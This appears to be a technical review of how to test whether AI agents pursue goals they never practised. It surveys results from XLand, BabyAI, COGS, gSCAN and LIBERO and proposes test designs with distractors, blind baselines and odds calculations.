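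The final agent earned at least one point in 95% of the test tasks, though this is a weak standard when the maximum is 900. Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a person, mostly because they required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold something or stand somewhere. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference score set by the best mixture of a fixed set of agents trained earlier in the project, so 100% doesn't mean perfect play.

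Task selection and network design also contributed to this result. At each stage, a program selected tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent, much like the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend. In one comparison, agents trained without this selection scored about 65% lower. The network also had a module for considering each option of a goal separately, and replacing it with a simpler design lowered the score by about 30%.

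### Hand-written tasks and where the agent failed

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. Some had features that the training generator could rarely or never produce. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900, but it never scored in several tasks.

In one of these, the target was on the far side of a chasm, and the agent had to build a ramp to cross it. The agent fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds had no inescapable places, so it had never needed to avoid one. It also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors, although it sometimes managed to build one.

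In another task, the agent had to get its opponent onto a particular floor. The opponent was trying to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to lead it there. The agent never did this until it had about 30 minutes of further training on the task.

The chasm and the ramps were difficult because of the world, not the goal, since "Be near the purple pyramid" is as simple as XLand's goals get. The agent probably understood what the goal required, G(g), but its estimate of how the world works, P̂, or its planning was inadequate. The opponent task is harder to classify, because most training games with such a goal would have been impossible and so offered little practice.

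### A general procedure or a nearby goal?

An agent that passes after very broad training may have learned a general procedure for turning goals into behaviour, as a factored agent would. Or the training goals may be so numerous that every held-out goal is close to one of them, and the agent can pass by slightly adjusting a habit it already has. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that someone could always describe their agent's success as interpolation between training examples, but reply that the test instructions were still of a different category from the training instructions.

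Some of XLand's results suggest that the agent learned a general procedure. When Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training, the agent did almost as well as if it had started with the new goal. In another test, it had to place three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two, but those two weren't near each other. It rearranged them for most of a minute, then stopped when the arrangement was right, although it couldn't see its score. So it could apparently recognise success, even if it found the solution by trial and error.

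Neither result rules out the second explanation. The goal-change test used only single-predicate goals, which the agent had almost certainly practised, so an entangled agent that was good at switching between habits could also pass it.

A better measurement would compare scores on held-out goals at different distances from the nearest practised goal. If the agent is adjusting habits it learned on nearby goals, its score should fall steadily as the distance grows. If it has a general procedure, distance should matter little once the designer allows for difficulty, for example by comparing the agent with others trained directly on the same goals. XLand's own distance wouldn't work well, for the reason given above, so the designer would need one based on how many components, or pairs of components, the agent has practised together.

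It may also help to look inside the network. Uselis and colleagues test whether a network represents a combination as the sum of its parts, so that

f(red square) ≈ u(red) + u(square),

where f is the network's internal response and each u is a vector for one component. They measure the fit with

R² = 1 − Σ‖f − (u₁ + u₂)‖² / Σ‖f − f̄‖²,

where f̄ is the average response and the sums run over all the images. A value of 1 means that the parts fully account for the response. In their experiments, R² exceeded 0.8 only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations, which was also when the networks did well on unseen ones.

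If the sum is exact, the response to a red square follows from three other combinations:

f(red square) = f(red circle) + f(green square) − f(green circle).

Uselis and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others perfectly, provided the component vectors are sufficiently independent. A network may therefore need wide coverage to develop such a representation but very little coverage to extend it.

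A high R² wouldn't be enough to show that an agent is factored, because it measures only how the network represents things, not how it uses them. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves that a network is guaranteed to generalise to new combinations only if its representation of each component is unambiguous and contains nothing superfluous, and its computation also follows the structure of the task.

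The result about two combinations also suggests a test of behaviour. A designer could take an agent that has already had broad training and teach it a new colour, purple, using only purple circles and purple stars. The designer would then send it to purple squares and triangles, with objects nearby that match only the colour or only the shape. An agent with a general procedure should need little training beyond the circles and stars, while one that depends on having trained on similar goals would probably need practice with most of the other purple shapes too.

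## Pretrained agents and goals met before training began

If an agent learns everything from its designer's training set, removing a goal from that set makes the goal new to the agent. A pretrained agent, however, starts from a model already trained on web text and often on images. Its designer can remove every red square from the agent's own training, but the pretraining data probably mentioned red squares many times. The designer usually can't measure this leakage.

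The leak from pretraining probably helps the agent most with G, the part of Plan(P̂, s, G(g)) that turns words into a target. Web text can teach a model what "red square" means, but it contains few demonstrations of walking to one in a particular gridworld.

### Replacing "hedgehog" with "bahufowu"

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) measured this kind of leakage in a language task with no agent. They used the *COGS* (2020) benchmark, in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Certain words appear in the training set in only one grammatical role. For example, "hedgehog" appears once, as a subject ("The hedgehog saw the cat"), and the test uses it as an object ("The cat saw the hedgehog"). *COGS* reports that all three networks it tested generalised significantly better with 100 examples per word instead of one.

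The language model T5 learned from about a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, so it had almost certainly seen "hedgehog" as a grammatical object. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) had found that pretraining greatly improved scores on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues asked how much of that success depended on the model having already seen words that the benchmark treated as new.

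Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words in two ways. One version used made-up strings such as "bahufowu", and the researchers searched T5's pretraining text to check that these strings didn't occur there. The other version added new tokens to T5's vocabulary, so the model had no learned representation of them. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned T5 on each version five times. They also wrote a control test that used the restricted words in the same role as in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

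| Restricted words | Whole generalisation test | Restricted words in new roles | Restricted words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Made-up strings (four kinds) | 64.2–69.2 | 74.0–79.8 | 69.9–78.3 |
| New tokens, random starting values | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New tokens, average of existing values | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |

Every version scored at least 99.8% on ordinary test sentences without restricted words. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated T5's ability to generalise, by 14 to 19 points based on the made-up strings and about 51 points based on the new tokens.

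The control test suggests a more cautious reading of the smaller figure. With made-up strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so it seems to have had trouble with strange strings in general rather than with putting a learned word into a new role. The new tokens are better evidence of a failure to combine learned words with new roles, since with random starting values T5 scored 79% in familiar roles and 37% in new ones.

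But pretraining can make a model worse at using tokens added afterwards. In a follow-up with a smaller T5, a version with no pretraining scored 74.9% on the new-token test, while the fully pretrained version scored 27.9%. The decline wasn't steady, as versions pretrained on 50 million and 100 million tokens scored 51.6% and 78.7%. A low score therefore doesn't show how the model would have done if it had never read "hedgehog".

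Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the made-up-string test on a set of geography questions and on SCAN's "turn left" split. Scores fell sharply for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch. Since the strings are not harder for every network, this supports the view that familiar words had been helping the pretrained models.

However, exposure to the words can't fully explain what pretraining adds. Orhan found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code (which does contain many English words), also improved scores on COGS and SCAN, although both benchmarks are in English. On SCAN's "jump" split, where Lake and Baroni's best network had scored 1.2%, Sun and colleagues report 95.0% for T5 but 0.4% for BART, another pretrained model whose training text must also have contained "jump" very often.

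Kim and colleagues argue that, even if the web contains no COGS formulas, keeping a combination out of fine-tuning tests whether a pretrained model can adapt to a task whose training data have gaps, rather than whether it can combine parts it has never seen together. They illustrate the difference with the "wug" test, in which a child hears the made-up word "wug" for one creature and has to name two. If the experimenter used "slug" instead, the child might just remember having heard "slugs".

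The objection is stronger for agents, because the designer withholds behaviour, which a model can't easily learn from text. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent is factored needs to know where the ability came from, though this may not matter to a company that only wants to know whether its agent will handle a new request.

### A language model learns BabyAI

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to act in BabyAI. Their version of the gridworld describes the agent's view in text, such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". The model is Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters. It receives a prompt p containing the goal, the possible actions and the latest observations, and it scores each action a by how likely it finds the action's name as the next piece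 of text:

score(a) = ∏ⱼ P(wⱼ | p, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁),

where w₁, w₂, … are the tokens in the name, such as "go forward". The agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to these scores. Reinforcement learning then raises the scores of actions that lead to success.

Before this training, Flan-T5 completed 11% of missions, no better than the 15% for random actions, so its knowledge of English was little help by itself. After 1.5 million steps of training on several tasks in a single room, it completed 89%. Carta and colleagues then made a series of changes and tested it without further training.

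| Change at the test | Is the goal new? | Trained agent (%) | Random actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 89 | 15 |
| Goals involving five withheld objects | Yes | 87 | 15 |
| Colours renamed ("vermillion" for "red") | No, only the wording | 87 | 15 |
| Objects renamed ("chair" for "key") | No, only the wording | 87 | 15 |
| Invented words ("faze dax" for "red key") | No, only the wording | 88 | 15 |
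| "Pick up" one object, then "pick up" another | Yes, as a sequence | 12 | 5 |
| Actions renamed ("move ahead" for "go forward") | No, only the wording | 12 | 15 |
| Everything in French, "go to" tasks only | No, only the wording | 2 | 30 |

The second row is the real held-out goal test. Carta and colleagues removed every training task whose goal involved a yellow box, red key, red door, green ball or grey door, but left these objects in the background. Spilsbury and Ilin's FiLM network had scored almost zero on a similar split, but Flan-T5 lost only 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

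It had a much easier way to find its target, though. The goal and the observation use the same words, so an agent told to "go to the green ball" can look for "green ball" in the text and read off the position written next to it. The agent did just as well with invented words such as "faze dax", a phrase it can't have learned from the web, because the renaming applied to both the goal and the observation. So neither pretrained knowledge of red keys nor skill at combining "red" with "key" as things to recognise explains the 87%. The result does support the claim that the agent could turn "2 steps left and 1 step forward" into suitable moves for a target it had never been sent to.

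(The main text of the paper mentions a 13% drop with invented words, which doesn't match the 88% in its table. A separate agent, trained only on "go to" tasks, fell from 82% to 74%.)

The high scores also come mostly from easy tasks. By the end of training, the agent had mastered "go to" and "pick up" but could not reliably unlock doors, and missions completed quickly count more often in the average. Its 12% on the new sequence is hard to interpret because it managed only about 20% on the practised sequences, such as "pick up the blue ball then go to the red box", and so had little skill to transfer.

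Renaming the actions hurt performance the most, although it changed the meaning the least. Carta and colleagues had prompted Flan-T5 to check whether phrases such as "go forward" and "move ahead" were synonymous, and used only the synonyms it classified as such. Yet with the new names, the agent did no better than if it had acted at random. The agent scores actions by their names, so training may have tied its behaviour to the original ones. Apparently, an agent can adapt to different targets and still depend on how its actions are worded.

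These results don't show whether pretraining helped with the held-out goals, because there was no useful comparison. The networks without a pretrained language model scored only 14 to 17% even on goals they had practised.

### New wording in a picture of the room

In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA, an image-and-text model with about seven billion parameters, to act in BabyAI using a picture of the grid from above. They trained it on 1,000 demonstrations of each of five kinds of task, then tested it on instructions reworded with synonyms that hadn't appeared in fine-tuning. The best version of the agent succeeded in 40% of episodes.

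This tests new wording, since the agent had practised the same kinds of goal under their original names. The main results don't include a score for the original wording, so it's difficult to say how much the new wording lowered the agent's score. The agent could have been poor at BabyAI generally. Its training set was small, and Szot and colleagues attribute part of the difference from Carta and colleagues' agent to the pictures.

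They give that earlier agent's score on the same test as 55%, which matches neither the 87% for renamed objects nor the 12% for renamed actions. The choice of replacement words may matter. Szot and colleagues refer to the part of the earlier paper that replaces "key" with "chair" and "ball" with "table". This is harmless in a text world, where the description changes too, but in a picture the key still looks like a key, so an instruction to go to the chair doesn't match what the agent sees. If they used that list, the 40% partly reflects instructions that were wrong for the picture.

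In the study, the model scored 8 points higher when it chose actions by their ordinary names than when it used a newly trained output layer, and 11 points higher than when the actions were named with arbitrary numbers. The knowledge of words it gained in pretraining helped it act, as Flan-T5's dependence on action names would suggest.

BabyAI was one of five environments in this study, and each separated training from testing differently. In testing, a tabletop robot received new phrasings and a new background, another robot arm got new starting positions, and a household robot had to pick up objects in unfamiliar houses. Only the fifth environment, about tidying a house, included tests meant to require new behaviour as well as new phrasings. The researchers also tried five new tasks with one of the robot arms, but only after fine-tuning it on 50 demonstrations of each. A single average across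 the five environments would therefore be a poor measure of how well the agent pursues goals it never practised.

### New goals and paraphrases at the same time

In *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) held out goals in a harder BabyAI world with nine rooms. They started with 800,000 recorded steps with no information about what the agent had been trying to do, and used a language model to help label which states satisfied each of about 500 training goals. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each goal, which is close to a textbook entangled agent. These policies succeeded in only 16% of attempts at training goals, partly because they covered only situations in the recordings.

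In the last step, Pouplin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on action sequences from all these policies. For comparison, they trained the original BabyAI network, which has no pretrained language model, on the same policies. The test used 100 goals that differed in meaning from the training goals, and paraphrases written by GPT-4. The table gives success rates in per cent.

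| Agent and grids | Practised goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI network, training grids | 69 | 15 |
| BabyAI network, new grids | 45 | 16 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, training grids | 65 | 55 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, new grids | 53 | 45 |

The two agents did about equally well on practised goals in familiar grids. On new goals, the BabyAI network lost 54 points and Llama lost 10. Pretraining clearly helped, but the paraphrases make it hard to tell how. A network that learned all its English from BabyAI instructions can't be expected to understand an unfamiliar verb, however well it combines the words it knows, so much of Llama's advantage might come from understanding the paraphrases. Testing new goals in the original wording, and practised goals in new wording, would separate the effect of new goals from the effect of new wording.

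The method also includes an optional step that may make the targets easier to find. In the paper's example, a language model simplifies the grid before the agent acts, marking the object to pick up with "O" and the destination with "L", and turning irrelevant objects into walls. If the main tests used this step in the same way, a pretrained model had already identified the target for the agent, much as Sikarwar and colleagues did when they gave their network the number of the target's cell. The 55% would then mostly measure how well the agent reaches a marked target.

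Pretraining alone wasn't enough for this world either. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B succeeded in 17% of attempts and the larger Llama-3-70B in 14%. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 reached 32%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the fine-tuned model combined separate skills. Pouplin and colleagues trained one agent to pick up boxes in grids without closed doors and another to open doors, then tested both on tasks that required both skills. Each scored 0%, as did the model without fine-tuning. An agent trained on both kinds of grid scored 60%. Because the model failed whenever its fine-tuning lacked one of the skills, pretraining alone can't explain the 60%.

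### What it takes to make a goal new

That experiment suggests checking any pretrained agent by removing one component entirely from its training and seeing whether it still passes. If it does, pretraining or some other leak has probably supplied the missing component. The check requires an extra training run for each component, which takes little compute in a gridworld but a lot for a large model.

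*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure which combinations a pretrained model has already seen, so it makes a related comparison by also testing the models on a random split, where training and test contain the same kinds of combination. The models did much better on the random split than on the held-out combinations. If pretraining had fully taught them the held-out combinations, withholding those combinations should have made little difference. Partial leakage is still possible, because it could have raised the held-out score without closing the gap.

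Invented words are an easy way to block leakage through text, but Kim and colleagues' results show that such words need a control, because a model may struggle with a strange word even in a familiar role. Invented words also block less leakage in a visual environment. Suppose a designer calls balls "daxes" and trains the agent to fetch blue and green ones. The agent can learn that a dax is a ball, and then use what pretraining taught it about red balls. To prevent this, the designer would need unfamiliar objects as well as unfamiliar names, but might then be testing whether the agent can see the objects properly.

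Changing the rules of the world can also prevent a pretrained agent from relying on what it has read about how the world works. Carta and colleagues trained a version of their agent in a world where "turn left" turned it right and "turn right" turned it left. It did worse at the beginning, then learned about as quickly as usual. This wasn't a test of held-out goals, but a designer could withhold goals in such a world. Cao and colleagues' BabyAI++ goes further by changing its rules between episodes. Both methods affect only the agent's knowledge of how the world works (P̂), so the model can still know from the web what a red ball is. A low score could also mean that old knowledge interfered, rather than that the agent couldn't pursue the goal.

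Another option is to create the test after the model's training data cutoff. This prevents the model from having memorised the test's answers, but it doesn't make the goals new. BabyAI can generate a new mission at any time, but "go to the red ball" is still a familiar goal in a new grid. The designer also has to choose goals that are themselves new. Once the test is public, later models may train on it, in which case it would no longer be held out for them.

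Keeping the test private avoids that but has the same limitation, because it protects only the particular test items, and the words and ideas in them may be common on the web. It also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Outsiders can see the reversed wording that got past the filter in BabyAI's door-opening level, and the doubtful counts in gSCAN's augmented data, only because the researchers published their lists and figures. Researchers who keep a test private could at least publish its rules for building goals, along with counts of how often each component and combination occurs in the agent's own training.

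A designer who has dealt with leakage still needs a blind baseline, because a pretrained robot model can score well while ignoring its instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found this in LIBERO.

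## Which kinds of new goal separate factored from entangled agents, and how to build the test

Across the experiments described so far, eight kinds of thing were new at test time. The table compares how factored and entangled agents should handle each one. It also lists shortcuts that could let an agent pass without being factored, and faults other than entanglement that could make an agent fail.

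| New at the test | Factored agent | Entangled agent | Shortcut that could imitate a pass | Other possible cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, with a practised goal | Should pass | Should pass | None needed, since a habit is enough | Long routes, locked doors, crowded rooms |
| Wording of a practised goal | Should pass if it knows the words | Should pass if it knows the words | Guessing the goal from one familiar word | Unknown words; a synonym that doesn't fit the picture |
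| Colour-shape combination | Should pass | Should go to a look-alike | Reading one word; a leaked goal; visiting objects in turn | Learned avoidance of the object; unfamiliar appearance |
| Verb-object pair | Should pass | Should fail if the right movements depend on the object | Using the same movements for every object | A property of the object that training never revealed |
| Target location or direction | Should pass if training taught the movements | Should stop at a practised place | A fresh view after each step, which splits the route into practised pieces | A turn missing from training; exact-match scoring |
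| Longer or nested instruction | Should pass if training shows how the parts join | Should follow a shorter, practised pattern | Scenes where the extra clause doesn't change the answer | Ambiguous grammar; small errors adding up |
| Component, such as "purple" | Should fail, apart from luck | Should fail, apart from luck | Elimination; pretraining | Missing information, which is the expected cause |
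| Rules of the world, with a practised goal | Should pass if it can learn the new rules | Should repeat its old behaviour | A route that avoids whatever changed | Too little evidence about the new rules |

### The most informative rows

New layouts, new wording and new components are poor tests because factored and entangled agents should do about equally well on them. BabyAI's 99.8% score in single rooms, for example, was on new layouts.

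The best single test is a new colour-shape combination. The agent knows both words, and a red square can appear anywhere a red circle can, so reaching it takes no new movements. The only new step is working out which object the instruction refers to. The likely shortcuts also have predictable success rates, so a designer can choose distractors that make them fail.

That test covers only G, the part of Plan(P̂, s, G(g)) that turns words into a target. A new target direction tests the planning, and gSCAN's 0% on south-west targets shows how different the two results can be. This second test is less clean because the new route may need a movement the agent never saw in training.

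If a verb takes the same movements for every object, as lifting does in Hill and colleagues' 3D room, an agent can carry out a new verb-object pair by repeating movements it learned in training. A verb whose movements depend on the object would be a better test, provided the agent can find out which movements the object requires.

Results on longer instructions are hard to interpret even when the grammar is clear. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time, independently, completes 86% of 15-action sequences but only 62% of 47-action ones, so even a factored agent with that error rate would score 24 points lower on the longer sequences.

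Changed rules test whether the agent can update P̂ while its goal stays the same. Apart from BabyAI++, the closest evidence comes from tests that force an agent off its route. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that transformers that had learned to produce routes between two places failed more often when some of their moves were replaced with other legal ones. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which a rule usually forced the model to take the move it rated least likely among the legal moves that kept the goal within reach. The model stopped at the goal on 63.6% of rides and made an illegal move on 25.6%. The map stayed the same in both tests, so a model with an accurate map only had to plan again from where it was.

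### Agents with a separate planner can fail too

The most serious objection to using any of these rows is that an agent built from separate parts may fail at a new goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind. Each has a world model, which predicts the effect of an action, and a planner, which searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. Only the planner uses the goal, so in principle the agent can be given any goal.

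The researchers trained the world models on recordings of expert behaviour in one task, then gave the planner goals from other tasks with the same physics. In the training task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In the new task, Avoid-T, it only has to move to a corner without touching the block. An agent using LeWorldModel succeeded in 84.7% of attempts at Push-T but 27.3% of attempts at Avoid-T.

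Nam and colleagues trace failures like this to the recordings. An expert that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next state well without looking at the action. If the expert always takes the action π(s) in state s, the predictor

P̂(s, a) = P(s, π(s))

makes no errors on the training data, whatever it does with other actions. (P here stands for the next state itself, since the example has no randomness.) Such a model is useless to a planner that wants to know what would happen if the agent moved away. When the researchers substituted other actions for the recorded ones, the models' predictions changed least in the situations where the experts' behaviour was most one-sided. The route-planning transformers fit this explanation, since the one trained on random walks coped better with detours than those trained on shortest paths.

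Part of the difficulty was perceiving the scene from images. A model given the true positions instead scored 92.7% on Push-T and 100% on Avoid-T. But its score fell to 70.7% on a task that required turning the block the other way, and from 74.0% to 16.7% when the task changed from inserting a peg to extracting one. Nam and colleagues didn't train any agents on the new tasks for comparison, so the new tasks may just be harder.

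One could reply that LeWorldModel's agent isn't really factored, because its P̂ has absorbed a habit from the old goal. Under the definition used here, the rest of a factored agent should still work when it is given a new goal, and in this case it didn't. That reply keeps the definition intact, but it means a low score shows only that some part of the agent depends on the practised goals, not that the agent lacks a separate planner.

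The objection matters most for new directions and new rules. In gSCAN's plain routes, an agent facing west never turns left, which is the same kind of gap as when an expert never moves away from the block. The objection matters much less for the red square, because the practised goals already take the agent to every part of the room.

### Working out the odds

To measure how strongly a result favours one kind of agent over the other, divide its probability if the agent is factored by its probability if the agent is entangled:

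odds = P(result | factored) / P(result | entangled).

Suppose an agent from the sixteen-goal world reaches the red square in 19 of 20 episodes. Assume that a factored agent succeeds 95% of the time, and that the rival is an agent that reads only the colour and so picks at random between two red objects. If the episodes are independent, the odds are

(0.95¹⁹ × 0.05) / (0.5¹⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 20,000.

A designer who first thought the colour-only agent was 100 times as likely as the factored one should now think the factored agent is about 200 times as likely as the colour-only one.

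On a new-layout test, the rival would also do well. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the same 19 successes give

(0.95¹⁹ × 0.05) / (0.9¹⁹ × 0.1) ≈ 1.4,

which is almost no evidence. The agent's score is the same in both cases, and only the rival's expected score has changed.

The figure of 20,000 is too high, though, because the 20 episodes aren't independent: they all use the same trained network and the same held-out goal. If the network happened to connect "red square" with the right object, it will succeed in nearly every episode, and if not, it will keep failing. This may be why the gSCAN baseline that Ruis and colleagues trained varied so much from run to run on yellow squares.

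Suppose one training run in ten gives an entangled agent that passes this particular goal by luck. The odds are then

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20,000) ≈ 10,

and more episodes can't raise them above 10. More training runs can. If three runs with new starting weights and different held-out goals all pass, and their luck is independent, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

Repeating the training runs doesn't help against leakage in the same way. If a filter lets "red square" into training under a different wording, it will do so in every run. A 1% chance of such a leak limits the odds to about 100 to 1, however many runs the designer does.

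Failing a test with a new goal is strong evidence of entanglement only when the designer has good reason to expect a factored agent to pass. Four of the five image-based models that Nam and colleagues tested had learned Push-T to some extent, and three of those four did far worse on Avoid-T. If three in four factored agents would fail a test, a failure is at most 4/3 times as likely from an entangled agent as from a factored one, even if every entangled agent fails.

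### Choosing the cells

The sixteen-goal world had four held-out goals, with each colour and each shape appearing in exactly one of them. The designer should plan several such sets from the start. Four sets are enough to hold out every goal exactly once. This table shows one way to do it, with each goal numbered by the training run that withholds it.

| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
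| **red** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **green** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **blue** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **yellow** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Run 1 is the original split. In each run, every colour and every shape appears in three training goals, so no component is rarer than another. The designer should fix the table before seeing any scores, to avoid favouring cells that turn out to be easy.

### Closing the routes of exposure

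The designer should record which object each training episode rewards or ends at, and discard the episode if that object is held out. Filtering only the words of the instruction isn't enough, as BabyAI's door-opening level showed. Checking the object catches "go to the square" when the only square is red, as well as a red square that is one step in a longer instruction. This check has to be rerun after any data augmentation. A separate check on the text should catch the phrase "red square" where it describes something other than the target, such as a landmark.

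The designer also has to decide whether red squares may appear in the background, where the agent could learn to avoid them. If the agent receives colour and shape as separate inputs, removing the red squares is probably better, since the agent can process a new pair anyway. An agent that works from images may need to see a few.

A pretrained agent has another route that the designer can't close, and needs the controls described in the previous section.

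### Distractors that don't reveal the target

A test room that contains only the target and its look-alikes can reveal the target. If a red square is placed with a red circle and a blue square, it is the only object that shares its colour with one object and its shape with another, so an agent could find it without reading the instruction. The look-alikes that McCallum and colleagues add in BabyAI-XGen, one for each attribute of the goal, could cause the same problem if the room contained nothing else.

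A more even arrangement includes all nine combinations of three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and star). Each object shares its colour with two others and its shape with two others, so nothing about the room indicates which one is the target. In run 1, this room contains three held-out goals (red square, green circle and blue star) and six practised ones.

| Rule the agent follows for "go to the red square" | Expected success (%) |
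|---|---|
| Match both words | about 95 |
| Match the colour only | 33 |
| Match the shape only | 33 |
| Ignore the instruction | 11 |
| Go to an object that was never a training target | 33 |
| Avoid objects that were never training targets | 0 |

These figures assume that the agent picks at random among the objects its rule allows. The episode should end at the first object the agent chooses, because otherwise the agent could visit all nine in turn.

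The fifth rule is easy to overlook. Without the green circle and blue star, the red square would be the only unfamiliar object in the room, and an agent could pass by matching the unfamiliar phrase to it.

Extra distractors also save episodes. In a room with two red objects, five successes in a row favour a factored agent over a colour-only one by (0.95/0.5)⁵, or about 25 to 1. With three red objects the odds are about 188 to 1. (Both figures still assume independent episodes.)

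### Checking that training settles the answer

Before training, the designer can write each rival rule as a short script and run it on the training missions. If "match the colour only" earns as much reward there as the intended rule, training doesn't reward the agent for learning the shape words, and the split is unfair. Training rooms therefore also need look-alikes, such as objects with the target's colour but a different shape. Running such scripts on gSCAN's tests would also have revealed, before any training, the skippable words that Wu and colleagues found there.

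The rule "never go to a red square" always survives this check, because ruling it out would mean showing the agent a red square as a target.

The designer should check the movements as well as the words. Nam and colleagues confirmed that each factor in their new tasks, such as the agent's position or its action, stayed within the range and the well-covered regions of the training data, but models still failed because the combinations of position and action were new. In a gridworld, the designer can count how often each pair of heading and action appears in training and look for gaps, such as gSCAN's missing left turn from west.

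It also helps to train one copy of the network on all sixteen goals, because its score on red squares measures how well the network does when the goal isn't new. That score is a better basis for the odds than an assumed 95%. If this copy reaches the red square only 60% of the time, the room is too hard or the agent can't see well enough, and a low score on the held-out version would be weak evidence that the agent can't pursue a new goal.

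### Running blind baselines

The designer should next run blind baselines, removing more than one input. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) did this with agents that follow written directions through photographs of real houses. They replaced the instruction, the images or both with zeros and kept the rest of the network the same. Every version still received its own previous action and a list of available moves. The table gives success rates in per cent.

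| Agent receives | Familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| Simple scripted walk | 15.9 | 16.3 |

In new houses, the agent without vision did better than the one with it. Even an agent with neither input slightly beat the scripted walk of up to five steps in a random direction. The routes have regularities that a network can learn from its own past actions. For example, they rarely turn left immediately after turning right.

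The full agent's poor result also depended on how it was trained. In the experiment above, training always kept the agent on the correct route. When Thomason and colleagues let agents follow their own choices during training, the full agent scored 21.8% in new houses and neither single-input version exceeded 14%. A blind baseline's score therefore depends on both the data and the training method, so the designer should train it the same way as the main agent.

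Balancing the answers in a test does prevent an agent from scoring well with only one of its inputs. The same study included two tests in which an agent answers questions about a scene. In one, the designers had randomised the scenes to balance the answers, and agents given a single input scored at most 43.5%, against 41.7% for always giving the most common answer. In the other, where half of the questions about the colour of a bathtub had the answer "grey", an agent given only the question scored 48.8%, while the full agent scored 64.0%.

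Robot benchmarks show the effect of the scene even more clearly. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model on LIBERO without instructions. It succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of attempts on the three parts where each scene has one task. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, it scored 9.8%, about the same as picking one of the ten at random. The model with instructions scored 97.4% there.

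Lian and colleagues express the problem as an inequality,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the scene v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If each scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, so training does not reward the agent for reading the instruction. In the nine-object room, with each instruction equally likely, the right side is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

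Training a blind agent shows how well an agent can learn to do from the data without the instruction. Blanking the instruction given to an already trained agent tests whether that agent uses it, which it may well do even on a benchmark that doesn't require it.

### Changing the goal and moving the target

Because the nine-object room is balanced, the designer can keep it fixed and give the agent all nine instructions from the same starting position. A good agent should go to a different place each time. The six practised goals act as a control because they share the room and the distractors with the three new ones. If the agent reaches the blue square and the green star but not the red square, a crowded room can't explain the failure.

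Swapping instructions between practised goals shows only that the agent's behaviour depends on the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports such a test on LIBERO-Goal, with the starting arrangement held fixed. The robot model carried out the swapped instruction, but it had practised all ten tasks in that scene, so it could have passed by memorising a separate behaviour for each instruction.

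The designer should also keep the instruction fixed and move the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, made both changes to tabletop scenes and recorded where each of six robot models first closed its gripper. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the models almost always reached for the requested object's training position. Either the scene's usual task or the instruction could explain this result, because both were associated with that position.

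When asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, three models still went to the location from the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. The other three mostly went to where the requested object had been in its own training scene. Their behaviour depended on the instruction, but they used it to select a remembered place. They would have passed a test that changed only the instruction and left every object in its usual place.

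One model, π0.5, sometimes found the moved object, and Zhang and colleagues worked out why. Inside the network, the instruction can affect the action directly or by marking the named object in the image. By a strict count, the model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes.

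So this agent has a partly factored route and an entangled one, and they compete. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because both routes lead to the same place unless someone moves the object. Strengthening the partly factored route and suppressing the entangled one, without further training, raised success on a larger set of moved-object tests from 16.6% to 40.8%.

A third change is to remove the target. *LIBERO-PRO* describes a model that was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that wasn't there. It reached for where the bottle usually was and closed its gripper.

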